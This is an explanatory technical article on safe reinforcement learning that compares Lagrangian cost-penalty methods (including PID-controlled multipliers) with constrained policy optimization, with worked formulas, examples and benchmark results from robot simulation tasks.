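# Projection-Based Constrained Policy Updates and Lagrangian Penalties in Safe Reinforcement Learning

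## Rewards, costs and budgets: the problem both methods solve

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that rates the result, and adjusts its behavior to get higher numbers. Safe reinforcement learning deals with tasks where some errors do damage, such as a robot hitting someone while it learns to work among people, or a system damaging a power grid while it learns to run it. Researchers usually track two quantities, a reward that measures how well the task is going and a cost that measures harm or rule-breaking. A person sets a budget for the cost, and the agent has to earn as much reward as it can within that budget.

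Two families of algorithms set out to solve the same mathematical problem: maximizing reward while keeping cost within a budget. Lagrangian methods multiply the cost by a weight, subtract the result from the reward, and train the agent on the difference. Constrained policy optimization and its projection-based relatives treat the budget as a limit that each update to the agent must satisfy.

### A robot, a circle and a strip

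*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) uses a simulated task named Circle. A robot on a flat plane earns reward for running around a wide circle and incurs a cost for every step outside a narrow strip through the middle. There are no walls, so only the cost marks the edge of the strip. For the simplest robot, a point mass, the circle has a radius of 15 and the strip extends 2.5 on either side of its center line, so only about a tenth of the circumference lies inside it.

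The reward at each step depends on the robot's position $(x, y)$ and velocity $(v_x, v_y)$:

$$r = \frac{x v_y - y v_x}{1 + \left|\sqrt{x^2+y^2} - \text{radius}\right|}$$

The numerator is large when the robot moves counterclockwise far from the center, and the denominator grows as it strays from the circle. At a speed of 1, the point mass receives a reward of 15 per step on the circle, but only about 0.19 halfway up the edge of the strip, at $(2.5, 0)$. The cost is 1 if the robot is outside the strip and 0 otherwise. Most high-reward positions therefore incur a cost, and a robot that must never leave the strip does best by running up one edge and down the other.

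The standard way to describe such a task is as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and the probabilities of starting in each state. In the humanoid version of Circle, a state is a list of 102 numbers and an action is a list of 10. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

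A policy, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for acting: for each state, it gives a probability to each action. Running the policy from a starting state produces an episode, and the return of the episode is the sum of its rewards. Many algorithms discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step, which gives the expected return

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

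Achiam, Held and their colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.995, so a reward 200 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. The goal of ordinary reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest $J$.

To improve a policy, an algorithm needs an estimate of how much each action helped. The value function $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows its policy. The action-value function $Q(s, a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy. The advantage of the action is the difference, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Suppose the robot is at the edge of the strip, about to follow the circle out of it, and its expected return is 100. If the expected return would be 103 after running on and 96 after turning back, those actions have reward advantages of 3 and −4. The algorithm trains a separate neural network, the critic,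 to predict these values from recorded episodes.

### Adding the budget

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with at least one cost function and a budget $d$ for each. The expected cost $J_C(\pi)$ has the same form as the expected return, with costs in place of rewards. The problem is then

$$\max_{\pi} \; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

A policy that meets the budget is feasible. The excess $c = J_C(\pi) - d$ measures how far the policy is over the budget, and it is negative when the policy is under budget. Eitan Altman's book on this formulation dates from 1999, and *SGPC* (2026), a method for safe reinforcement learning, still starts from the same kind of problem. For small tasks with known rules, linear programming finds the best feasible policy exactly. Controlling a humanoid with 102 state variables is far too large a problem for this, so tasks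 like it need approximate methods.

In Circle the budget was 5 for the point mass and 10 for the humanoid. A humanoid that spent a whole 1,000-step episode outside the strip would run up a discounted cost of about 199, so a budget of 10 allows it roughly a twentieth of that. (In the experiments the budget applied to a padded cost, which also counts the predicted probability of leaving the strip soon. This makes the real allowance somewhat smaller.)

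Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object to putting safety penalties, such as one for leaving the strip, into the reward function. A designer usually knows how much harm is acceptable, they argue, but cannot work out before training which penalty will produce that amount. With a budget, the designer states the acceptable amount directly. The budget only limits harm that the cost function measures, so a humanoid that knocked someone over inside the strip would incur no cost.

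A budget limits a policy's expected cost but gives no credit for reducing that cost further once the limit is met. With a budget of 10, a policy with an expected cost of 12 fails, however much reward it earns. Policies with expected costs of 10 and 4 both pass, and whichever earns more reward is better. A weighted sum of reward and cost with a fixed weight, by contrast, improves as much when the cost falls from 4 to 3 as when it falls from 12 to 11. Ray and colleagues defend ignoring differences below the budget on the grounds that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, past which a lower cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. That seems right for a limit on motor temperature and less obvious for a count of collisions. Their own scoring rule does not fully follow this reasoning either. If two agents meet the budget and earn the same return, the rule favors the one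 with the lower cost per step over the whole of training, because fewer unsafe things happened.

The budget also limits only the average cost, so a trained agent can have a very costly episode without exceeding it. For example, a policy with a cost of 0 in nine episodes and 100 in the tenth has an average cost of 10, which meets a budget of 10. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise distinguishes the cost of one episode from the expected cost, and the standard CMDP constrains only the expected cost. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about single actions and proposes a filter that checks each action against a threshold before the agent carries it out. Other researchers change the constraint to limit the probability of a very costly episode, or the average cost over the worst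 few percent of episodes.

### How a policy changes in training

In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and its behavior depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, the parameters $\theta$. The policy gradient $g$ is the direction in parameter space in which the expected return rises fastest. *Uncertainty-Aware Policy Optimization* (2020) gives its usual form:

$$g = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

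Here $A$ is the reward advantage, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the direction that makes action $a$ more likely in state $s$. A step along $g$ therefore makes each action more likely if it did better than average and less likely if it did worse. Replacing the reward advantage with the cost advantage gives the cost gradient $a$, the direction in which expected cost rises fastest. (From here on, $a$ means this gradient unless it appears in brackets with a state, where it still means an action.) To a first approximation, a small change $\Delta$ in the parameters changes expected reward by $g^T\Delta$ and expected cost by $a^T\Delta$.

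These estimates hold only near the current policy, so the algorithm has to limit its steps. A limit on the distance in parameter space works badly because, as OpenAI's *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, a teaching page, explains, small differences in parameters can produce very large differences in performance, and one bad step can ruin a policy. It is better to measure how much the behavior changes. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new action probabilities:

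$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

This is zero only if $p$ and $q$ are the same. It is not a true distance, because swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes the result.

Suppose a policy picks how hard to push by drawing from a bell curve, and training moves the mean by 0.1. If the standard deviation is 1, the old and new curves overlap almost entirely and the KL divergence is 0.005. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the same shift gives 0.5, a hundred times as much. The trust region is the set of policies whose KL divergence from the current one, averaged over the states the agent visits, is at most $\delta$. OpenAI's page suggests values like 0.01 or 0.05 for $\delta$, and the Circle experiments used 0.01. A limit of 0.01 allows the shift for the wide curve but not for the narrow one, where the divergence is 50 times the limit.

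Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) also involves a choice between a penalty and a limit, even without costs. According to the original paper, *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), the theory supports subtracting a penalty for KL divergence from the objective, but a good penalty coefficient was hard to choose in practice. TRPO therefore sets a hard limit on KL divergence instead.

Computing the KL divergence exactly for every possible step would be too slow. Both the divergence and its slope are zero at the current policy, so for small steps the curvature is what counts:

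$$D_{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^T H \Delta$$

$H$ is the Fisher information matrix, which records how sensitive the policy's behavior is to each direction of change in the parameters. For the mean of the bell curve, $H$ is a single number, 1 in the wide case and 100 in the narrow one. If cost plays no part, the best step within the trust region is

$$\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^T H^{-1} g}}\; H^{-1} g.$$

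Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ shortens the step in directions that change the policy's behavior a lot and lengthens it in directions that barely change it. The algorithm then tests the step on the recorded data and shrinks it if it exceeds the KL limit or fails to improve the estimated reward.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $d$ | Budget: the highest expected cost allowed |
| $c$ | Excess: current expected cost minus $d$ |
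| $g$ | Gradient of expected reward |
| $a$ | Gradient of expected cost |
| $H$ | Fisher information matrix |
| $\delta$ | Size of the trust region |
| $\lambda$ | Cost weight, or Lagrange multiplier |

Notation varies between papers. Achiam and colleagues write $b$ for the cost gradient, $\nu$ for the cost weight, and $\lambda$ for the multiplier on the trust region.

### What holds at the best feasible policy

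The cost weight $\lambda$ belongs to the CMDP itself, whichever algorithm someone uses to solve it. At the best feasible policy, provided the cost gradient there is not zero, some number $\lambda$ satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions:

$$g = \lambda a, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad c \le 0, \qquad \lambda c = 0.$$

Suppose a policy with two parameters sits exactly on the budget, with $a = (1, 0)$, so only the first parameter affects cost. If $g = (3, 1)$, the agent can gain reward by raising the second parameter without adding cost, so the policy is not the best one. If $g = (3, 0)$, every small change that gains reward also adds cost, so the policy stays at the boundary, with $\lambda = 3$. If $g = (-3, 0)$, the agent can gain reward by moving back inside the budget, which is why $\lambda$ cannot be negative.

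The last condition requires either $c$ or $\lambda$ to be zero. When the best policy uses less than its full budget, $\lambda = 0$ and therefore $g = 0$, as if there were no budget. This does not happen in Circle, where agents trained without the constraint exceed the limit.

When the budget binds, raising it by one unit increases the achievable reward by about $\lambda$ units. This gain can vary a lot between tasks. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents under budgets of 10 and 25, with an automatic rule adjusting $\lambda$. In a task where a simple robot drives to a series of goals past hazards, the average return was 22.8 under the larger budget and 6.6 under the smaller one. In a version of Circle, the two returns were about the same, 41.8 and 42.4.

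The KKT conditions are a local test. Many parameter settings of a neural network can satisfy them, some much worse than others, and the conditions cannot be used to tell how training reached a particular setting.

### Two critics in both families

Boundary methods and Lagrangian methods usually both keep reward and cost separate for most of the process. Achiam and colleagues estimated reward and cost advantages with neural network value functions, and they built their Lagrangian comparison method to match their own as closely as possible, including the trust region. The Lagrangian method also computed $g$ and $a$ separately, and the key difference was how it set $\lambda$. Spoor and colleagues, who study only Lagrangian methods, also define separate value functions for reward and cost.

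The two families differ in how they update the policy. A Lagrangian method combines the reward and cost advantages into one weighted signal, while a boundary method uses the cost to limit where the step may go. After training, the policy network chooses actions without the critics. Could someone who watched the policy act, or looked inside the network, tell which role the cost had played?

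## Lagrangian methods: folding the cost into one weighted advantage

In a Lagrangian method, the cost weight $\lambda$ acts as a price on cost. For a CMDP with one budget, the Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

Suppose an opponent looks at each policy and picks the $\lambda$ that makes $L$ as small as possible. If the policy is over budget, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can push $L$ down without limit by raising $\lambda$. If the policy is feasible, the lowest value the opponent can reach is $J(\pi)$, by making the second term zero. The policy with the highest $L$ against this opponent is therefore the best feasible policy.

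Training works in the other order. The algorithm holds $\lambda$ fixed, improves the policy, and then adjusts $\lambda$. (For CMDPs both orders lead to the same optimal value under mild conditions, a property called zero duality gap.) While $\lambda$ is fixed, the term $\lambda d$ is a constant and makes no difference to which policy is best, so the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with reward minus $\lambda$ times cost at each step. The gradient of $L$ is $g - \lambda a$, and the policy gradient formula turns this into

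$$g - \lambda a = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\big(A_R - \lambda A_C\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right],$$

where $A_R$ and $A_C$ are the reward and cost advantages. The algorithm only has to replace the reward advantage with the summed advantage, $A_R - \lambda A_C$. This is why people can add a Lagrangian to almost any reinforcement learning method with a few lines of code.

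### One iteration of PPO-Lagrangian

The most common version is PPO-Lagrangian. It builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a simpler relative of TRPO. PPO compares how likely an action is under the new policy with how likely it was under the old one, and it removes the incentive to push this ratio outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits two suites of simulated tasks, Safety Gym and its successor Safety-Gymnasium, with popularizing PPO-Lagrangian as a baseline. One iteration goes as follows:

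1. Run the current policy for a batch of steps and record the reward and the cost at each one.
2. Estimate $A_R$ and $A_C$ for every recorded action with the two critics.
3. Combine them into $(A_R - \lambda A_C)/(1+\lambda)$.
4. Take several gradient steps on the policy with this combined number as the advantage.
5. Change the weight: $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a step size.

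Some implementations change $\lambda$ before they update the policy, so that the new weight already applies to the current batch.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) introduced the division by $1+\lambda$ to keep a large $\lambda$ from making the whole gradient large, which can destabilize learning. The division gives reward a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$ and cost a weight of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which sum to 1, and it doesn't affect which policy is best for a given $\lambda$. The paper also explains that the method needs two critics because a single critic trained on the weighted sum of reward and cost, as in some earlier methods, goes out of date whenever $\lambda$ changes, and $\lambda$ may change quickly.

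Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5, the step size is 0.01, the budget is 25 and the measured cost is 35. The excess is 10, so the new weight is $0.5 + 0.01 \times 10 = 0.6$. Now take two actions that the agent could choose in the same state. A shortcut past a hazard has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 3. A slightly better steering angle has a reward advantage of 0.2 and a cost advantage of 0. Their scores are

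$$\frac{2 - 0.6 \times 3}{1.6} = 0.125 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.2 - 0.6 \times 0}{1.6} = 0.125.$$

The policy update treats the two actions identically because their weighted advantages are equal, even though the shortcut adds substantial expected cost and the other action adds none. At the old weight of 0.5, the shortcut's weighted advantage would have been higher, at 0.33 against 0.13. At 0.7, it would be negative.

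Some versions are an exception because they apply PPO's limit to the reward and cost terms separately, as Stooke and colleagues do, and as Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) do in *CSPO*. The first gradient step on a batch is still the same for both actions, and their updates can differ only late in the process. If later steps make the shortcut so much more likely that the ratio leaves the permitted range, its reward term stops contributing to the gradient, while its cost term continues to lower its probability. The better steering angle has no cost term to do this.

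The budget affects the policy only through $\lambda$ and doesn't appear in the summed advantage. Two agents with a cost of 35 and the same $\lambda$ would get the same policy update on the same data, even if one had a budget of 25 and the other a budget of 50. Their updates would start to differ when $\lambda$ next changed, because it would rise for the agent with the budget of 25 and fall for the other.

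Training can settle only when both the policy and $\lambda$ stop changing. The policy stops when $g = \lambda a$, and $\lambda$ stops when the excess is zero, or when the policy is under budget and $\lambda$ is already zero. These are the KKT conditions again, so a Lagrangian run that settles has reached a point that passes the local test for the best feasible policy, but getting a run to settle is difficult.

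### Why the weight lags and oscillates

Apart from the floor at zero, $\lambda$ is the starting weight plus a running total of past excesses. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, write it as

$$\lambda_t = \lambda_0 + \eta \sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1} c_\tau,$$

where $c_\tau$ is the excess at iteration $\tau$. Engineers call this integral control. A running total responds slowly, and it goes on rising for as long as the policy is over budget, even if the cost is already coming down quickly.

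The table shows how a weight that starts at 0.5 changes as the cost falls from 45 to 15, with a budget of 25 and a step size of 0.01. The last column adds a second term, 0.02 times the current excess. Both rules are given the same costs here so that their weights are comparable. In a real run, the costs would respond to $\lambda$ and would soon differ between the two rules.

| Cost | Excess | $\lambda$, running total only | $\lambda$ with the extra term |
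|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 20 | 0.70 | 1.10 |
| 40 | 15 | 0.85 | 1.15 |
| 35 | 10 | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| 30 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 25 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | −5 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 15 | −10 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

Under the running total, the weight peaks just as the cost falls to the budget. If a weight of 0.7 would hold the cost at 25, a weight of 1.0 pushes the cost lower, and the agent gives up reward to be safer than the budget requires. The weight returns to 0.7 only after the shortfalls below the budget add up to 30. It then keeps falling until the cost rises above the budget again, and the cycle repeats. Stooke and colleagues observed this pattern in training, with the weight a quarter of a cycle behind the cost.

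A larger step size makes $\lambda$ respond sooner, but the proofs that Lagrangian methods converge assume that $\lambda$ changes more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that this assumption implies many policies may exceed the budget before the penalty takes full effect.

The usual ways of speeding up gradient methods don't solve the problem either. In *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) showed that ordinary momentum, which carries part of each past step into the next one, raises the weight by more when the violation is shrinking and by less when it is growing, the reverse of what is needed. On a small classification problem, momentum and the popular optimizer Adam both failed to reach the correct weights. People still use Adam in practice. SafePO, a library of safe reinforcement learning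 algorithms, uses it for smoother updates, according to the documentation page *Lagrangian Methods*. The example code on that page has a budget of 25, a starting weight of 0.001 and a step size of 0.035. Adam rescales its steps by the recent size of the gradient, so its first step is about 0.035 whether the excess is 1 or 25. A plain gradient step would be 0.035 in the first case and 0.875 in the second.

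### Adding proportional and derivative terms

The remedy that Stooke and colleagues proposed is the PID controller, a standard device in engineering that regulates things like temperature and speed. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative. The weight becomes

$$\lambda_k = \max\big(0,\ K_P\,c_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D\,\partial_k\big),$$

where $c_k$ is the current excess, $I_k$ is the running total of excesses, held at or above zero, and $\partial_k$ is the rise in cost since the last iteration, or zero if the cost fell. The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$, called gains, set the strength of each term. If $K_P$ and $K_D$ are zero, this is essentially the traditional rule.

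With the proportional term in the last column of the table above, the weight rises sooner and starts to fall while the policy is still over budget. The derivative term responds to whether the cost is rising or falling. If the cost rises from 15 to 20 under a budget of 25, the other two terms still push toward a low weight, but the derivative term adds $5K_D$ before any violation. The integral term is still necessary because the proportional term vanishes when the excess is zero, and a binding budget needs a positive weight to keep the policy from exceeding it.

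A mechanical analogy makes the damping precise. If the policy parameters and the weight both change continuously, the parameters follow the equation

$$\ddot\theta + M\dot\theta + \eta\,c\,a = 0,$$

where $M$ is the curvature of $-J + \lambda J_C$. This describes a weight on a spring. The last term is the spring, which pulls harder the further the policy is from the budget, and $M$ acts as friction. With too little friction, the policy swings back and forth. A proportional term of strength $\beta$ changes $M$ to $M + \beta\,a a^T$, which adds friction to any movement that changes the cost and leaves other movements alone. Stooke and colleagues derived this for a constraint that must hold with equality, and they left a more rigorous analysis to later work.

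Their experiments used PPO in four Safety Gym tasks, where robots work toward goals in an arena full of hazards. The most complex robot, Doggo, has four legs and 12 joints. In a hard Doggo task with a cost budget of 50, they tested a wide range of integral gains $K_I$ with the proportional gain $K_P$ at 0, 0.25 and 1, averaging four runs per setting. With a proportional term, the oscillations were mostly indistinguishable from noise for $K_I$ above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high for $K_I$ below 0.1, so the usable values spanned a thousandfold range. In all four tasks, the proportional term also reduced the total cost above the budget, summed over training, for every useful value of $K_I$ below 0.1.

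In another Doggo task, raising $K_I$ to 0.1 without a proportional term also removed the oscillations, but it lowered reward. The cost's share of the gradient, $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, jumped between its extremes from one iteration to the next, so at many iterations the agent learned almost nothing about reward. A derivative term removed the remaining overshoot. In 2020 these were the best results on the benchmark.

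Later tests have been less clear-cut. Zhang and colleagues measured how often agents broke the budget during training, using four learning algorithms in two tasks. PID control reduced violations in seven of the eight combinations. For PPO, the rate fell modestly, from 68% to 62% in a task where a car pushes a box and from 81% to 72% in a race-car task, and the standard deviations across runs were between 11 and 25 points. PPO's rates were 42% and 47% with the paper's own controller, which estimates disturbances during training and gradually tightens an initially loose budget. *Saute RL* (2022), which also proposes its own method, found no significant difference between a PID rule and a traditional one, even after extensive tuning.

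Belouadah and colleagues found that whether PID control outperformed PPO-Lagrangian depended on the task. With a cost budget of 25 and five runs per task, PID control earned a return of 1,579 in a task with a hopping robot, against 607 for PPO-Lagrangian, and both stayed within the budget. In Point Goal, a driving task with hazards, PID control earned 6.4, against 21.8 for PPO-Lagrangian. Their own method, CSPO, keeps the traditional running total and adds a term proportional to the excess. The added term acts only when the policy is over budget, and it is weaker where the cost changes steeply with the parameters, because a given step changes the cost more there. CSPO earned 23.8 in Point Goal at a cost of 23.7.

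### Fixed weights against automatic ones

All of these rules try to find a good value of $\lambda$ during training. One way to judge them is to compare them against a good value found by brute force, as Spoor and colleagues did in the March 2026 version of their study.

They used eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In four, a point robot navigates around hazards, and in the other four, a walking or running robot has to move forward quickly without exceeding a speed limit. For each task, they trained PPO agents with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10, each about 21% larger than the one before, and with 10 random seeds per weight. They plotted average return against average cost over the last 5% of training. The resulting curve, an empirical frontier, estimates the highest return available at each level of cost.

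They used the same runs to find the weight at which the average cost should equal a given budget. They then trained new agents at two budgets per task, using this fixed weight, the traditional gradient rule, or a PID rule. In total, there were 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each. Each cell in the table below gives return, then cost, and the last column shows the rule with the highest average return among those whose average cost met the budget.

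| Task | Budget | Fixed weight | Gradient rule | PID rule | Best within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 10 | 43.4 / 3.91 | 42.4 / 9.61 | 41.3 / 4.10 | Fixed |
| Point Circle | 25 | 45.2 / 4.75 | 41.8 / 19.94 | 46.1 / 23.37 | PID |
| Point Goal | 10 | 5.8 / 8.49 | 6.6 / 9.06 | 22.3 / 27.47 | Gradient |
| Point Goal | 25 | 23.8 / 25.48 | 22.8 / 25.52 | 24.7 / 30.84 | None |
| Point Button | 25 | 3.8 / 14.11 | 5.6 / 26.73 | 5.4 / 24.85 | PID |
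| Hopper | 25 | 1,292 / 6.31 | 1,683 / 24.54 | 1,444 / 26.56 | Gradient |
| Hopper | 400 | 1,980 / 428.91 | 1,683 / 357.75 | 1,713 / 347.49 | PID |
| HalfCheetah | 400 | 4,089 / 283.79 | 2,940 / 315.36 | 3,366 / 386.97 | Fixed |
| Ant | 25 | −2,602 / 0.52 | 3,387 / 27.75 | 3,332 / 18.60 | PID |

Across the 16 combinations of task and budget, the gradient rule did best in seven, PID in six and the fixed weight in two. No rule met the budget in the remaining one. The gradient rule stayed within budget most reliably. Its average cost exceeded the budget in four combinations, by at most 11%, compared with seven combinations each for the fixed weight and PID.

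The fixed weights did worse than one might expect, given how much data was used to pick them. At a budget of 25, five of the eight ended with a cost below 7. In Point Circle, a weight of 0.8 should have given a cost of 25 based on the sweep, but the new agents ended at 4.75, while the PID agents used nearly the whole budget, at 23.37. Spoor and colleagues note that results like this still come close to the frontier, and they attribute small deviations from the curve to smoothing. Smoothing may also explain this large miss. If the cost drops sharply between two neighboring weights, smoothing turns the drop into a gentle slope, and a weight read off that slope may correspond to a cost that hardly any real run produces. Achiam and colleagues had also found fixed penalties sensitive to the chosen value.

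### What the slope of the frontier explains

Let $R(C)$ be the highest return available at cost $C$. With a fixed weight $\lambda$, the agent maximizes $R(C) - \lambda C$, and on a smoothly curved frontier the maximum is where the slope $dR/dC$ equals $\lambda$. A small error in $\lambda$ changes the cost little where the slope changes quickly, but a lot where the frontier is nearly straight. Suppose return rises by 0.2 for each unit of cost from 0 to 100. A weight of 0.19 then leads the agent to a cost of 100, and a weight of 0.21 leads it to a cost of 0. On Point Button, where the frontier's slope is roughly constant, the fixed weight meant for a cost of 25 gave a cost of 14.

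(The weights in this study are not in units of reward per unit of cost. Spoor and colleagues used a rescaling from the PID paper, which multiplies the cost gradient by the ratio of the two gradients' lengths, so that reward and cost pull equally hard at $\lambda = 1$. Otherwise, multiplying all rewards by 10 would multiply the right weight by 10 too.)

An agent that ends well under budget loses a lot of return where the frontier is steep and very little where it is flat. In Hopper, a task with a hopping robot, the frontier is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and steep again after that. At a budget of 25, the agent trained with the fixed weight ended at a cost of 6 and a return of 1,292, while the agent trained with the gradient rule ended at a cost of 24.5 and a return of 1,683. At a budget of 400, the gradient rule led to a cost of 358, but the return was still 1,683.

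Spoor and colleagues conclude that no update rule performs best in every case because the frontier's slope varies between tasks and between budgets within a task. A rule that tends to end under budget does well where the frontier is flat and badly where it is steep. This explanation is reasonable, but they compared the slopes and the winning rules by eye, and at least two other things could produce the same mixed results.

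The results are noisy enough that several of the winners could easily change with other seeds. In Point Circle with a budget of 10, the three returns differ by about 2, and each has a standard deviation of 3 to 5. In HalfCheetah, a running robot, the fixed weight met the budget of 400 with an average cost of 284, but the standard deviation was 428, so some runs must have gone far over the budget.

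The other is the choice of gains. The PID rule ran with $K_P$ and $K_I$ both at 0.0001 and no derivative term ($K_D = 0$). These gains may have been too small for some tasks. In Point Goal with a budget of 10, the PID agents ended with a cost of 27.5. If the weight changes once per batch of 20,000 steps, a run has 1,750 updates, and an excess of 17.5 at every update would raise the weight by about 3.1. Starting from 1, the weight would end near 4.1, below the fixed weight of 4.67 for this budget. By this estimate, the weight was still rising when training stopped. That would also help explain why PID control had high returns and high costs in Point Goal here, but met a budget of 25 almost exactly in the tests by Belouadah and colleagues, with a return of 6.4. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one set of gains.

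Their practical advice doesn't depend on which explanation is right. They recommend testing each method at several budgets, such as 20 and 150 for Point Circle or 5, 200 and 400 for Hopper, to cover both steep and flat parts of the frontier. They also say one could train with a stricter budget than the real one, since a rule that meets the budget on average can still produce individual agents that exceed it.

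The frontiers depend on the learning algorithm. In a smaller test on Point Circle, with 15 weights and five seeds, Spoor and colleagues replaced PPO with soft actor-critic, which reuses old data. The curve had a different shape, and PPO achieved the better trade-off. An empirical frontier therefore shows only what one algorithm reached, and better policies may exist above it.

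## Constrained policy optimization: the budget as a limit on each step

Constrained policy optimization (CPO) computes a new cost weight for every update rather than accumulating one across updates, so the weight doesn't lag behind the cost. Each calculation uses the amount by which the current cost exceeds the budget, so two agents with the same policy and data but different budgets can differ in their very next update.

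### A problem that recorded data can answer

Ideally, each update would choose the best policy that lies both inside the trust region and within the budget. But the cost of a candidate policy depends on which states it visits, and the algorithm only has data from the current policy. If $\pi_k$ is the current policy and $\pi$ the candidate, the exact change in cost is

$$J_C(\pi) - J_C(\pi_k) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi,\;a\sim\pi}\left[A_C(s,a)\right],$$

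where $A_C$ is the cost advantage under the current policy. Achiam and colleagues keep this formula but take the states from the current policy instead of the candidate. The update then solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\;a\sim\pi}\left[A_R(s,a)\right]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\;a\sim\pi}\left[A_C(s,a)\right] \le d, \qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

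This is called a surrogate problem. The surrogate cost has the right value and slope at the current policy, so it is accurate for small policy changes. It becomes inaccurate when the new policy reaches states that the old one rarely visited. For example, a robot that has just learned to run faster may reach the edge of the strip too quickly to turn, and the recorded data would contain few such moments.

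The same theory also supports a stricter update, which adds a safety margin to the predicted cost that grows with the square root of the KL divergence. If the first policy is feasible, every later policy is guaranteed to be feasible. But for discount factors near 1, the margin grows so quickly that the steps would be very small. "Constrained Policy Optimization" therefore replaces the margin with a trust region, which allows larger steps but gives up the strict guarantee.

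### Solving for the step

CPO next replaces reward and cost with their straight-line approximations and KL divergence with its curvature, which leaves

$$\max_\Delta\; g^T\Delta \quad\text{subject to}\quad c + a^T\Delta \le 0, \qquad \tfrac12\Delta^T H\Delta\le\delta.$$

There is one unknown for each policy parameter, about 9,000 in the humanoid version of Circle. The dual problem has only two, a cost weight $\lambda$ for the budget and a second multiplier $\kappa$ for the trust region. For any $\lambda \ge 0$ and $\kappa > 0$, the following expression is at least as large as the best reward gain that an allowed step can achieve:

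$$\frac{u - 2\lambda v + \lambda^2 w}{2\kappa} - \lambda c + \kappa\delta,$$

$$u = g^TH^{-1}g,\qquad v = g^TH^{-1}a,\qquad w = a^TH^{-1}a.$$

If some step satisfies both limits with room to spare, the smallest value of this expression equals the best gain. The minimizing pair also gives the step itself:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\kappa}\,H^{-1}(g-\lambda a).$$

When the budget affects the step, the solution is

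$$\lambda = \frac{v+\kappa c}{w}, \qquad \kappa = \sqrt{\frac{u - v^2/w}{2\delta - c^2/w}}.$$

The number $v$ measures how far the reward and cost gradients point the same way. On the boundary, where $c = 0$, the weight is just $v/w$. A positive excess raises it, and room under the budget lowers it. (The solution in the paper's appendix leaves out the factor of ½ in the trust region, so code that copies it literally uses only half of the KL limit.)

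Computing $H^{-1}$ directly is impractical, since $H$ has about 81 million entries for the humanoid policy. The algorithm needs only $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}a$, and it approximates each with the conjugate gradient method, which repeatedly multiplies vectors by $H$. The remaining work is arithmetic with a few numbers.

There are three cases:

- **The budget is slack.** The ordinary trust region step keeps the predicted cost within the budget, so $\lambda=0$ and CPO takes the same step as TRPO.
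- **The boundary is active.** The ordinary step would break the budget, but other steps in the trust region would not. CPO takes the one with the largest predicted reward gain, using the formulas above.
- **No step is enough.** The policy is so far over budget that nothing in the trust region brings it back, which happens when $c>0$ and $c^2/w>2\delta$. CPO then ignores reward and lowers the predicted cost as much as it can:

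$$\Delta = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{a^TH^{-1}a}}\;H^{-1}a.$$

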